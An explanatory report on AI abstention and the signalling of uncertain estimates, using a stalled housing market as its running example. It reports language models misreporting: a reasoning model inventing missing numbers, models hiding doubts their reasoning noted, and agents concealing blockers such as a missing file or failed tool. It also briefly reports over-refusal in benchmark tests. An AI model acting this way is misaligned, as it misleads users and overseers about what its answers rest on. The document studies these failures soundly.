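The benchmark counted a reply as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing, so an answer given with such a caveat also counted. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human judges 88% of the time. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

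Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknown facts to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Across versions of the Llama model with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), size had almost no effect on average recall.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, with the ordinary models that developers had built them from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science, the subjects they were built for. This was surprising because writing out the steps might be expected to help a model notice that a fact is missing. When the researchers deleted the background from a mathematics problem, one reasoning model made up the missing numbers and used them to produce an answer.

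The written steps often included doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally detect, to some extent, whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't include a warning when it can't. This is worse for a lender than if the model had not detected the problem, because the model had already produced the warning the lender needed.

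The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published versions from successive steps of its training. In most groups of questions, abstention improved while the model learned from example answers and people's preferences, then got worse when the developers rewarded it for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that this clear-cut reward discouraged the model from expressing doubt. The result fits Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring, though it comes from one family of models.

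The datasets closest to the stopped market contain questions about things that have changed. For one of them, FreshQA, the researchers treated a question as unanswerable if its correct answer had changed since the model's training data ended. Models that answered the other questions more accurately tended to abstain less on the unanswerable ones. A model that can accurately report last year's prices might likewise report them when asked for this year's.

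### The newest models

The models in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and o1, are several generations old. AA-Omniscience tests newer models on factual knowledge in fields including business, law and health. It adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for declining, so scores run from −100 to 100. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the test in November 2025, the leading models scored only slightly above zero.

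On *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores highest, at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The improvement is larger than it looks, because the new version dropped questions that had become too easy.

The leading models got there in different ways. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly, the most of any model. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong and answered the remaining 10% only partly or not at all. Gemini 4 Carbon gave a wrong answer to only 11% of the questions that it did not get right. Together with its score of 54, this implies that it got about 59% of all questions right and 5% wrong. With other penalties, the same replies would score roughly:

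| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 68 |
| 1 | 54 | 46 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon under the usual scoring, which has no penalty for wrong answers. It would also be the better choice when a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A user who needed answers to be at least 75% certain, which corresponds to a penalty of three points, would do far better with Gemini 4 Carbon. These figures describe only this test, and either model might decline more often if the user stated a stricter threshold.

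Newer models don't always decline more often. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the older set of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But of the questions it did not get right, it answered 72.6% rather than declining, compared with 63.6% for its predecessor. The two changes cancelled out, so the overall scores were level.

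AA-Omniscience is good evidence that developers can now build models that often decline to answer when they lack a fact. The stopped market is a harder case because the model has learned a price for the terraced house that was right until recently. A high score on a test of fixed facts doesn't show that a model would detect when one of those facts had gone out of date.

### The cost of declining too often

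Gemini 4 Carbon had a low error rate, but it left more than a third of the questions unanswered or only partly answered, and it might have got some of them right. AbstentionBench also included answerable questions, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that when the models abstained, they were usually right to, so the main fault of that generation was abstaining too rarely.

Refusals can greatly lower a model's score in one field while barely changing its average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by a company called Vals AI. When Claude Fable 5 refused a question, Vals AI sent the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. With this backup, the system scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, the second-best result. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56% and the model dropped to 94th place. Its overall score across the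 company's tests fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

Those refusals came from Anthropic's protective policies, not from doubt about the answers. But an average refusal rate could be just as misleading for a model that declined out of doubt. A lender who checked only the average could miss that the model refused to value almost every farmhouse.

The right balance depends on the user, and a general language model serves many kinds of user. A lender can set a minimum confidence score for its own AVM, but a chatbot may get the same question about the terraced house from a lender, an heir with a tax return due or a curious neighbour, and it usually can't tell who is asking. That is a practical reason to let users state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. A chatbot also has options between a bare number and a refusal, such as giving the heir a rough figure with the reasons to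 doubt it, and telling the lender that the figure isn't good enough to lend against.

### Scoring a range of prices

AbstentionBench and AA-Omniscience mostly deal with answers that are right or wrong, but a price estimate is nearly always wrong by some amount. Counting an estimate as right if it is within 10% of the sale price would allow the same scoring, but it would treat errors of 11% and 50% as equally bad. It would also encourage the model to give its single best figure without stating its uncertainty.

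If the model gives a range instead, statisticians can use the interval score, on which lower is better. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the price 90% of the time,

$$\text{score} = (u-l) + 20 \times (\text{distance from the price to the range}).$$

The distance is zero if the price is inside the range. The first term penalises ranges that are too wide to be useful, and the second penalises misses. The multiplier is 2 divided by the permitted share of misses, which is 0.1 here.

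Suppose a language model must choose between two ranges for the terraced house, and a lower score is better. The narrow range, £275,000 to £325,000, scores 50,000 if the house sells for £300,000. If it sells for £260,000, the range misses by £15,000 and scores 350,000. The wide range, £240,000 to £320,000, scores 80,000 either way. If those are the only two possible prices and $q$ is the chance of the lower one, the narrow range has an expected score of $50{,}000 + 300{,}000q$. The wide range is better if the chance that prices have fallen is more than one in ten. Training on this score would encourage a model to widen its range after reading that lenders had withdrawn their offers.

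When a chatbot writes "I am 90% confident that the price is between £275,000 and £325,000", the 90% is part of the generated text and may not match how often such ranges are right. To find out, a lender could ask for 90% ranges for 200 homes and compare them with the sale prices. If the 90% were accurate, about 180 ranges would contain the sale price, and the count would rarely fall outside 172 to 188 by chance.

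The homes must have sold after the model's training data ended, and the model must not be able to look up the prices. Otherwise it could produce accurate ranges from prices it already had access to. A lender could also ignore the stated ranges and build conformal ranges from the model's past errors. Both approaches need sales from the new market, so neither can show how good the ranges are while sales have stopped.

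### A third of the frames

It is easier to test whether a model becomes less confident when some of its evidence is removed. In January 2026, *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* tested this on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos, first from up to 18 still frames and then from six. Each time, it also stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.

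Its average confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804. The study also measured the probability that the model gave to its chosen letter when asked for a single-letter answer, and this rose slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. The paper concludes that the model does not "know when it does not know".

That conclusion is too strong for the main result. Confidence should match the chance of being right. Losing two-thirds of the frames raised the error rate only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so a small drop in confidence was about right. Withholding answers with a stated confidence below 0.71 still kept the error rate on answered questions at about 9%, with the system answering 53.7% of questions instead of 63.7%.

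The paper's example supports this reading. One question asks how a brown dog keeps a white dog down. With all the frames, the model correctly answered that the brown dog used its paws, with a confidence of 1.00. With six frames, it chose a wrong answer with 0.70 confidence. The paper presents this as overconfidence, but 0.70 is below the 0.71 threshold, so the answer would have been withheld.

Another part of the study, in which the model saw six frames from only the first half of each video, gives better evidence of overconfidence. In the single-letter version, the model's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while its average confidence fell only from 0.871 to 0.861. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 4.7 to 8.8 percentage points. It grew by a similar amount when the model saw only the second half. With one model and 300 questions, chance could account for part of these increases.

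Missing half of a video also resembles a market where sales have stopped more than seeing fewer frames throughout does. Frames spread over a whole video still show roughly what happened, just as a few sales a month would still show roughly where prices were. If the events that matter all come after the last frame, the earlier frames may give the model no reason to doubt its answer.

### Learning from a thumbs-down

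Users can also tell a language model when it gets something wrong. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) uses this feedback to adjust how often a system answers. The system replies "I don't know" when its confidence score for an answer is below a threshold. The user responds to each answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but never supplies the right answer.

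For each question, the method picks a threshold at random from a list, favouring those that have worked well. Suppose it picks 0.6, the answer has a score of 0.74, and the user gives a thumbs-down. Every threshold up to 0.74 would have let the same wrong answer through, so the method makes all of them less likely in future. Updating many thresholds from one reaction lets the method learn much faster. If it had picked 0.8, the system would have declined, and the method would not have found out whether the answer was right.

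The guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses both the questions and the right answers, so it covers concept shift as well as covariate shift. The number of wrong answers beyond the permitted share grows no faster than the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the permitted share is 10% and the system answers nearly everything. Ignoring constants, it might make 10 extra errors in its first 100 answers, for an error rate of 20%. After 10,000 answers it might have made 100 extra errors, for a rate of 11%. Lee and colleagues report that the method kept errors under control in tests with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1, including when the source of the questions changed.

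Like that of Gibbs and Candès's adaptive ranges, this guarantee holds only over the long run. The method also relies on users knowing whether an answer is right. That is reasonable for trivia, but nobody knows what the terraced house is worth while sales are stopped. A homeowner might give £300,000 a thumbs-up because they like the figure, and the system would learn to keep quoting it.

### What search can and cannot find

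Many language models can now search the web, read files and run programs. This changes which questions they should decline. If the answer to a question has changed since a model was trained, the model should usually look up the new answer rather than decline. If it can't search, it should say that its information may be out of date.

In the stopped market, the model could use search to find out that sales had stopped, which lenders had withdrawn their offers and whether sellers had cut their asking prices. But it couldn't find the current sale price of a terraced house if no such house had sold. It would still have to judge how far prices had moved, and its reply should make clear that this part is a judgement.

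Search could also make a model overconfident. Suppose it estimates £300,000 from its training data, then finds the same figure in an online valuation and an estate agent's guide. If all three rely on sales from before the shock, they amount to one piece of evidence.

Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces invented answers, but point out that a test with no penalty for errors still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful. A model with tools therefore also has to report when a tool has failed.

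### When the file is missing

Suppose a lender asks an AI agent to value 40 homes using a spreadsheet of recent sales, but the spreadsheet is missing from the folder. The agent could stop and ask for it, or estimate the values from its training data and say so. If it fills in the values without mentioning the missing file, the lender will assume they reflect recent sales. The agent can avoid this without a detector or confidence score because it has direct evidence that something went wrong.

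Software developers call an obstacle that stops their work a blocker. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on its GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models, has a section titled "Blocker Deception".

A lender could instruct the agent to report any such obstacle. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions on when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, without many more needless refusals. They doubted that this would fix the models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty. Instructions may work better for a missing file, since the agent only has to report what happened. The lender would still have to test them, for example by removing a file on purpose.

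Developers also want models to ask for missing information before they start. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the result. If the user doesn't reply, according to the company, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits before consequential decisions. This is OpenAI's account of its own product, but the policy is sensible for estimates too. The agent can ask the lender whether a house has two bedrooms or three. But if no house in the town has sold since March, the lender probably can't supply the missing price either, so asking would only delay the warning.

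A broken tool is harder to spot than a missing file if it returns something that looks like a normal result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a broken search tool among its tests for deceptive behaviour towards users. When an agent estimates house prices, a failed search and a search that correctly finds no recent sales can both return nothing. The agent should retry a failed search, but a true absence of recent sales is evidence that the market has stopped, which the lender needs to know along with the estimate.

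## How should an unreliable estimate be signalled?

Suppose the town's house sales stopped in March. By May, the only new evidence is that a buyer pulled out of a purchase at £300,000 and the best new offer for that house was £265,000. The valuation model still values the terraced house at £300,000. Its operator could report this in at least four ways:

- £300,000, with a general caution that the figure is less certain than usual
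- a range of £240,000 to £320,000
- £295,000 if lenders resume normal mortgage offers, or £255,000 if they don't
- no value, because no similar house has sold since March

Someone would have to choose the range and the two scenario values by judgement, because the model's records stop in March. The table shows what three readers would learn from each report: a lender considering a £270,000 loan, a fund that owns 200 such houses, and an owner who wants to sell.

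| Report | Lender | Fund | Owner | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300,000 with a caution | The loan is 90% of a doubtful figure | A doubtful total of £60 million | A possible asking price | The size and direction of the likely error |
| £240,000 to £320,000 | The house could be worth £30,000 less than the loan | A total between £48 million and £64 million | An asking price of £300,000 could be far too high | Why the range is so wide |
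| £295,000 or £255,000 | The house covers the loan only if mortgage lending recovers | A total of £59 million or £51 million | A reason to watch what lenders do | How likely each case is, and what else could happen |
| No value | A reason to send a surveyor or wait | No total, so no unit price | No guide to an asking price | What the house was worth in March, and the £265,000 offer |

Besides a range for each house, the fund needs to know whether the doubt is about individual houses or the whole market, because the range could be the same in both cases. Unrelated errors would mostly cancel out across the 200 houses, but if the whole market has fallen, all 200 estimates are too high and the total could be close to £48 million.

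Giving no value also hides information that some users could safely use. A lender considering a £100,000 loan would be well covered even if the house were worth only £240,000.

### The valuers' argument about ranges

Valuers have debated how to report uncertainty for more than thirty years. In 1994 the Mallinson report, commissioned by RICS, recommended that the profession develop common ways to measure and express it. The Carsberg report of 2002 again recommended that RICS find an acceptable method that would help clients without confusing them. Valuers still have no standard measure. Thorne (2020), who had helped to develop both the RICS and the international guidance, wrote in *Valuation uncertainty* that many valuers and clients "remain unclear" about what the warnings are meant to convey.

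In March 2020, RICS suggested a clause in which valuers would ask clients to attach "less certainty – and a higher degree of caution" to a valuation than normal. The clause didn't specify how much less certainty, so a client whose warehouse was valued at £10 million could not tell whether the valuer thought it might be worth £9.5 million or £7 million.

Nick French, who teaches valuation, gives the main argument for reporting a range in Property Chronicle's *Property Valuation* (2020). A valuation is a spread of possible prices, with the more likely ones near the middle, and the spread widens when there are no sales. A valuer who reports only the middle figure doesn't show that the spread has widened. With a range, a lender could base its loan on the bottom figure.

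French nevertheless concludes that valuers have to give clients one number. A company's accounts and a fund's unit price both need a single figure, and if the valuer doesn't choose it, a client who knows less about the market will have to. RICS also advises against using a range to disclose uncertainty.

Another argument against ranges is that a reader could easily mistake a guess for a measurement. Economists often use "risk" for chances they can measure and "uncertainty" for those they can't, and Thorne argues that valuers need to distinguish the two clearly. A range based on past errors measures risk, but a range given after a shock is partly a guess. *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* describes a similar problem in science, where doubts about the quality of evidence are harder to express as an interval than statistical error is. A valuer worried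 about being sued would also have a reason to make the range very wide.

These are good reasons not to replace the number with a range, but weaker reasons not to give a range alongside it. A valuer could report £300,000 for the accounts and add that, in their judgement, the true figure could be as low as £240,000. A client given only a general caution has to guess how far off the figure might be, with less information than the valuer had.

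French also told clients that it was pointless to change valuer, because every valuation would be equally uncertain. But the uncertainty varied by type of property, which is why the RICS forum could lift its warning for supermarkets a year before hotels. A clause that doesn't quantify the uncertainty can't show that difference.

### Readers notice a warning but not its size

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2020) compared numerical ranges with verbal statements of uncertainty in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read short news-style texts containing a figure, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the figure. Others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that the figure was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

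Across the four experiments, the sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, a moderate effect, while the range lowered it by 0.15. The sentence also lowered trust in the people who produced the figure by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range hardly lowered it. In a fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article. Those who saw a range thought the unemployment rate was slightly less certain (by 0.19 standard deviations) but did not trust it measurably less.

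The researchers present the small effect of ranges as good news for statisticians who want to be open without losing the public's trust. But a valuer whose figure may be £40,000 too high needs readers to trust that figure less. Words did this better than a range, with slight harm to the valuer's reputation. The harm may vary, since *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes a study in which giving a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range lowered trust in scientists generally. These experiments also measured what people thought of a figure, not whether they would have lent money based on it.

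The study also found that adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people think a figure was uncertain, so calling an AVM's output an estimate probably warns nobody. Nor did people see a figure as clearly more uncertain when its range was twice as wide, or when the text said "a lot" instead of "somewhat" higher or lower. The researchers suggest that without context, people could not tell whether a range was wide. Likewise, an owner who sees a range of £240,000 to £320,000 may not realise that it is wider than the usual £275,000 to £325,000 unless the report includes both.

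Showing uncertainty visually doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) notes that error bars are easy to read but overemphasize the values inside them, and that a curve showing how likely each value is can avoid this. McGrath, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *When Does Uncertainty Matter?*, tested such curves on 95 people, mainly students and researchers, who estimated apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Participants made an estimate, saw a model's figure, and then revised their own. Some also saw a narrow or wide curve of possible rents around the model's figure. Even those who saw a wide curve ended up at least as close to the model's figure as those who saw no curve.

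McGrath and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty can persuade people to agree with a model. The differences between the groups were only marginally significant (p = 0.07), so it is safer to conclude that a wide curve did not make people noticeably more cautious. The researchers treated the model's figure as the true rent when they scored participants, so we can't tell whether agreeing with it was a mistake.

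### "I'm not sure, but…"

A language model can express doubt in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this in *I'm Not Sure, But…* with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from an AI system that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". The researchers chose these answers at random, so the phrase did not indicate which ones were wrong.

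| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| No AI answers | – | 74.2% | 64.7% |

The first-person phrase made people more accurate overall, mainly because they copied fewer of the AI's wrong answers. The impersonal phrase, which is closer to the valuers' clause, had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw the first-person phrase still did much worse than people who had no AI.

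Part of the improvement probably came from participants checking the answers. Those who saw the first-person phrase checked 34% of the answers that expressed doubt online, and 23% of those that didn't. People can look up the answer to a medical question, but they can't look up the current price of the terraced house when sales have stopped, so a warning that works by making people check may work less well there.

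The wording used to express confidence strongly affects whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". A developer could therefore make users ignore a good estimate or accept a poor one by changing a few words.

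More recent work is less encouraging about numerical scores. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people similar medical questions. A single uncertainty score for each answer had no statistically significant effect on how often people agreed with the AI or how often they were right. Highlighting the uncertain words raised agreement from 67% to 73%. Separate scores for each step of the reasoning made people check less often. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions instead of 56%. With 48 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects, but more detail about uncertainty didn't always make people more careful.

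Other results are mixed. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023) found that people made better decisions when they saw a model's uncertainty. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a study in which expressions of doubt made people accept fewer answers without becoming more accurate. It also describes a study in which showing the AI's confidence didn't improve decisions because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. A surveyor with no new sales to work from would have the same problem.

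### Hiding the number

If a doubtful estimate sways people even when it carries a warning, it may be better not to show it. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 198 people who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. An AI model had been too unsure to classify any of the 80 photographs, and its best guess was right for half of them.

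People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9% when they also read that the model had deferred to them. The researchers think the message may have made people concentrate harder. Showing the model's guess lowered accuracy, though adding a warning reduced the harm. The published averages imply that people were right about 56% of the time when they saw the guess without a warning, and about 59% with one.

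The guess had more influence on people who were less sure of their own answers. That is a concern in a stopped market, where nobody is sure. If a lender asks a surveyor to value the terraced house, the surveyor should arrive at a figure before seeing the model's £300,000. An owner usually has no independent figure to protect, so hiding the estimate from them does less good.

Withholding a prediction can also mislead people. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients who were short of breath. An AI model estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some clinicians saw every prediction. Others saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones and a few of the right ones. For the conditions where this happened,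 the results were:

| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the AI from causing unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some read the deferral as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, although every clinician in that group had ticked a box to confirm that it did not mean this.

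This revises Bondi and colleagues' result, in which people did better when they knew the model had deferred. An important difference is that the Serengeti volunteers had one question for each photograph, while the clinicians saw some predictions beside others that were missing. A property report could cause the same mistake if it rated a house's flooding and subsidence risks as "low" but left the damp risk blank, because a buyer might read the blank as no damp. The report should instead give a reason, such as "not assessed, because no surveyor has visited".

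Experience with similar tools may help. When predictions were withheld, the share of treatments missed rose by two percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 points among the others, although the two groups also differed in age and profession. Jabbour and colleagues cite *Learning to Trust* (2026) as evidence that people can learn how far to trust an AI system. That learning requires feedback, which lenders would not get while sales were stopped.

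### A warning on every estimate

Villavicencio and colleagues note that the major chatbots all carry warnings that they can make mistakes, yet users often accept wrong answers without checking. They didn't test whether people ignore these warnings because the warnings are so common. The experiments on medical questions and photographs can't answer this either, because each took about half an hour or less. People might respond to "I'm not sure, but" at first and stop noticing it after hundreds of questions.

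Whether or not people tire of it, a warning on every estimate has a more basic flaw, which is that it doesn't show which estimates most need checking. If a lender receives 100 valuations and can afford to send surveyors to only 20 of the houses, a warning on all 100 doesn't help it choose which 20. JLL created this problem when it used one clause for all 41 groups of properties in Dubai.

Occasional warnings may also help people judge estimates that don't carry one. In a study by Kim and colleagues, some participants sometimes saw the AI say "I'm not sure, but". When the AI gave a wrong answer without that phrase, these participants were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw it. The analysis was exploratory, so the result needs repeating.

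### What the warning should contain

If the system states why its estimate is unreliable, the user can judge whether a surveyor is likely to help, but won't necessarily be more cautious. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explaining why an AI was uncertain did not change people's confidence in their decisions, although the AI's stated level of certainty did.

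The warning should also identify the cases it affects and whether their estimates are likely to be wrong in the same direction. A lender can then concentrate its checks on those cases, and a fund can judge whether the errors will cancel out.

An AI system should give the likely size and direction of the error beside its usual margin, because readers are poor at judging a range on its own. For example, "Normally within £25,000, but now possibly £60,000 too high" is more useful than a general caution or a range alone. The system should also indicate whether the range comes from data or judgement.

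Users also need to know what they can still use the estimate for. A £300,000 estimate that could be £60,000 too high is good enough for a small loan but not for a fund's unit price. Otherwise, each user has to work this out alone, and in 2016 fund managers drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of clause.

Finally, the warning should include the condition for removing it, such as a certain number of new sales or a successful test of the model. Otherwise it could stay in place long after the market has recovered and become another warning that people have learned to ignore.

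### A warning that software can act on

Often another program uses an estimate before a person sees it. A lender's software might divide a £270,000 loan by the £300,000 estimate, get 90%, and approve the loan because that is within its limit. A caution in an attached letter would not affect the calculation. The FCA's 20% rule could trigger action partly because a declaration of material uncertainty is either present or absent, so a manager can add up the buildings covered by one.

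A confidence score is not enough, because it wouldn't change when the market stopped. Bondi and colleagues' system produces a separate yes-or-no signal to defer, but calculates it from the model's score. The valuation system needs a signal that evidence from outside the model, such as a count of recent sales, can also switch on.

Leaving the value blank without a code to explain it is risky too. One program might treat the blank as zero, and another might fill it with last month's £300,000, which would restore the figure that the operator meant to withhold. A better output for the terraced house would be:

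```json
{
  "valuation_date": "2027-05-14",
  "value": null,
  "status": "FLAGGED",
  "doubtful_value": 300000,
  "cause": "NO_RECENT_SALES",
  "last_similar_sale": "2027-03-09",
  "affected": "ALL_HOMES_IN_TOWN",
  "errors_shared": true,
  "likely_direction": "TOO_HIGH",
  "possible_range": [240000, 320000],
  "range_basis": "VALUER_JUDGEMENT",
  "usual_margin": 25000,
  "uses": {
    "maximum_loan": 180000,
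    "fund_pricing": false,
    "guide_for_owner": true
  },
  "review_after_new_sales": 4,
  "ends_when": "MODEL_PASSES_TEST_ON_NEW_SALES",
  "message": "I'm not sure what this house is worth now. It was worth about £300,000 in March, but no similar house has sold since. It could now be worth as little as £240,000. Please don't set a price from this figure alone."
}
```

The usual "value" field is left empty so that older software that doesn't recognise the warning won't find £300,000 there. That software could still mishandle the blank, so each user should test that their program stops when the field is empty. Newer software can read the doubtful value together with its limits.

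The lender's program would have a loan limit of £180,000, which is 75% of the bottom of the range, though a more cautious lender could set a lower limit. The program could approve a loan of £150,000 but would send the £270,000 application to a surveyor. The fund's program would stop before calculating a unit price and alert the manager. The owner would see only the message, which uses the first-person wording that worked best in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Somebody would review the warning after four new sales, because four ordinary sales are usually enough to detect a £40,000 fall in prices.

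## Who should decide to stop estimating, and when to resume?

Somebody has to decide when to put a warning on the terraced house and when to lift it. A rule built into the model could do part of the job, and the rest could fall to the lender using the model, a body that follows the whole market, or a regulator. Each has different information:

| Who decides | What they know | What they tend to miss |
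|---|---|---|
| The model, by a built-in rule | The description of every house | A fall in prices that leaves the descriptions unchanged |
| The lender or surveyor using it | The size of the loan, the state of the house, local news | Sales and failed sales that competitors handled |
| A market-wide body | Evidence from many firms | What is unusual about one house or one loan |
| A regulator | Harm to outsiders, such as investors who stay in a fund | Week-to-week changes in the market |

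A built-in rule is enough for the converted chapel because its description is unusual. For the terraced house, the evidence is probably scattered among many firms. Suppose nine lenders have each seen five sales since the shock. None can reliably detect a £10,000 fall in prices alone, but together they have 45 sales, enough to detect it eight times in ten. But pooling evidence doesn't settle what to do about a particular loan, because a small loan may be safe when a large one is not.

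### How the valuers divided the decision

During the pandemic, valuers gave these jobs to different people. The RICS forum of leading firms assessed each part of the market. Each valuer then decided whether to declare uncertainty about a particular property, and had to record the reasons. The FCA decided what a declaration meant for a property fund. A JLL valuer wrote in Estates Gazette about calls in which valuers from different firms shared recent sales evidence and then drew their own conclusions.

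RICS and the forum's members disclaimed all liability for losses from a valuer's decision to add, keep or remove a declaration. The firms with the widest evidence therefore bore no liability for the forum's view, while a valuer who followed it could still be sued. The disclaimer can fairly be defended, because the forum had not inspected anyone's building and firms might not have shared their evidence if they could be sued over the result.

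The arrangement probably gave valuers less freedom than it appears to. The forum's recommendation would have worked much like a rule, because almost every valuer had the same reason to follow it. A valuer who departed from it had to defend the choice alone, without being able to cite the judgement of the profession's largest firms.

A market-wide view also depends on who forms it. Ireland had its own forum, which used nearly the same wording and the same division of responsibility. According to *Valuation Guidance* from SCSI, the Irish surveyors' professional body, the Irish forum stopped recommending declarations for warehouses four months after the UK forum did, and for student housing almost eleven months after. The Irish market may have recovered more slowly, or the Irish forum may have been more cautious. Neither forum published a numerical test that would show which explanation is correct.

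RICS still uses this division of labour. On 27 January 2026 the UK prime minister announced a cap of £250 a year on ground rents, which many flat owners in England and Wales pay to whoever owns the land. An investor who had bought the right to collect £400 a year might soon receive only £250, but nobody knew when the law would change or what it would finally say. Nine days later, RICS reported in its *Residential ground rent investment UK valuation leaders forum commentary* that forum members were declaring material uncertainty in most valuations of such investments. RICS warned valuers not to assume similar effects on other homes, left the decision to each valuer and repeated the disclaimer. Such a quick and narrow response is easier when the cause is a single announcement.

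### Who wants a warning, and who wants it gone

A warning takes a valuer little effort to add, and English courts have held a valuer liable for failing to give one. Valuers therefore have a reason to warn too often. RPC advises surveyors not to use the warning clause to reduce their own risk, and says it won't protect them if their analysis was careless. The clause may protect a valuer accused of failing to mention the uncertainty, but not one accused of ignoring a relevant sale.

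Clients can push in the other direction. *The influence of clients on valuations* reports interviews with senior property executives in New Zealand, where clients commonly review valuations in draft. Knowledgeable clients could influence valuers through their expertise and the information they supplied. Some of this influence is useful, since a client may know about a lease the valuer missed. But people may not admit to improper pressure in an interview, so evidence from the valuations themselves is more convincing.

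In *Can Institutional Investors Bias Real Estate Portfolio Appraisals?*, Crosby, Devaney and colleagues found evidence that investors influenced appraisals in the last three months of 2007, when UK commercial property values were falling fast and sales were scarce. Open-ended funds faced heavy withdrawals and wanted their valuations to fall quickly so that departing investors would not be overpaid. Closed-end funds, which don't buy units back, wanted valuations to hold up because they had often borrowed against their buildings, and lower values could breach the terms of their loans.

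The researchers compared individual buildings, allowing for the type of property, its size and its yield before the downturn. Valuations of buildings in closed-end funds fell by about 2% less than those of buildings owned by insurance companies, while valuations in open-ended funds fell by about 1% more. On £100 million of similar property, the two kinds of fund would differ by about £3 million. The type of owner had no detectable effect on the valuers' estimates of rent. All of the difference came through the yield, the part of a valuation that depends most on judgement when nothing is selling.

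Crosby and colleagues had no details about the individual valuers and could not observe any client asking for a different figure. They also studied valuers' figures, not their warnings. Still, if clients can influence the yield a valuer uses, they could presumably influence a warning clause too. RICS's 2020 advice gave them an opportunity to do so, because it encouraged valuers to keep discussing with clients when the declaration might end, though it also reminded valuers to stay objective.

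The pressure increases when a warning can close a fund. Fund managers and valuers told the FCA that managers were better placed than valuers to decide on a suspension. Under the exception to the 20% rule, managers and depositaries make the final decision. A manager can suspend a fund without the depositary's agreement but needs that agreement to reopen it. If the depositary refuses to let a fund stay open, or does not reply in time, the manager must suspend it.

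A known trigger may also encourage investors to withdraw their money early if they expect valuers to declare uncertainty soon. Withdrawals rose at other funds after the first suspension in 2016, which makes this plausible, but those investors were reacting to a closure, not anticipating a declaration. Respondents to the FCA also worried that investors who had been locked in might all ask to leave at once when a suspension ended.

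### The same pressures on software

AI developers have the same reason as valuers to attach a general warning to everything, since it takes little effort and may help in a dispute. They have a stronger commercial reason not to withhold estimates. Suppose two suppliers sell AVMs to the same lenders, and one stops giving values when the town's sales stop. The other still returns a value for nine homes in ten and may win the business. Its errors will not appear until sales resume, and the cautious supplier may have lost its customers by then.

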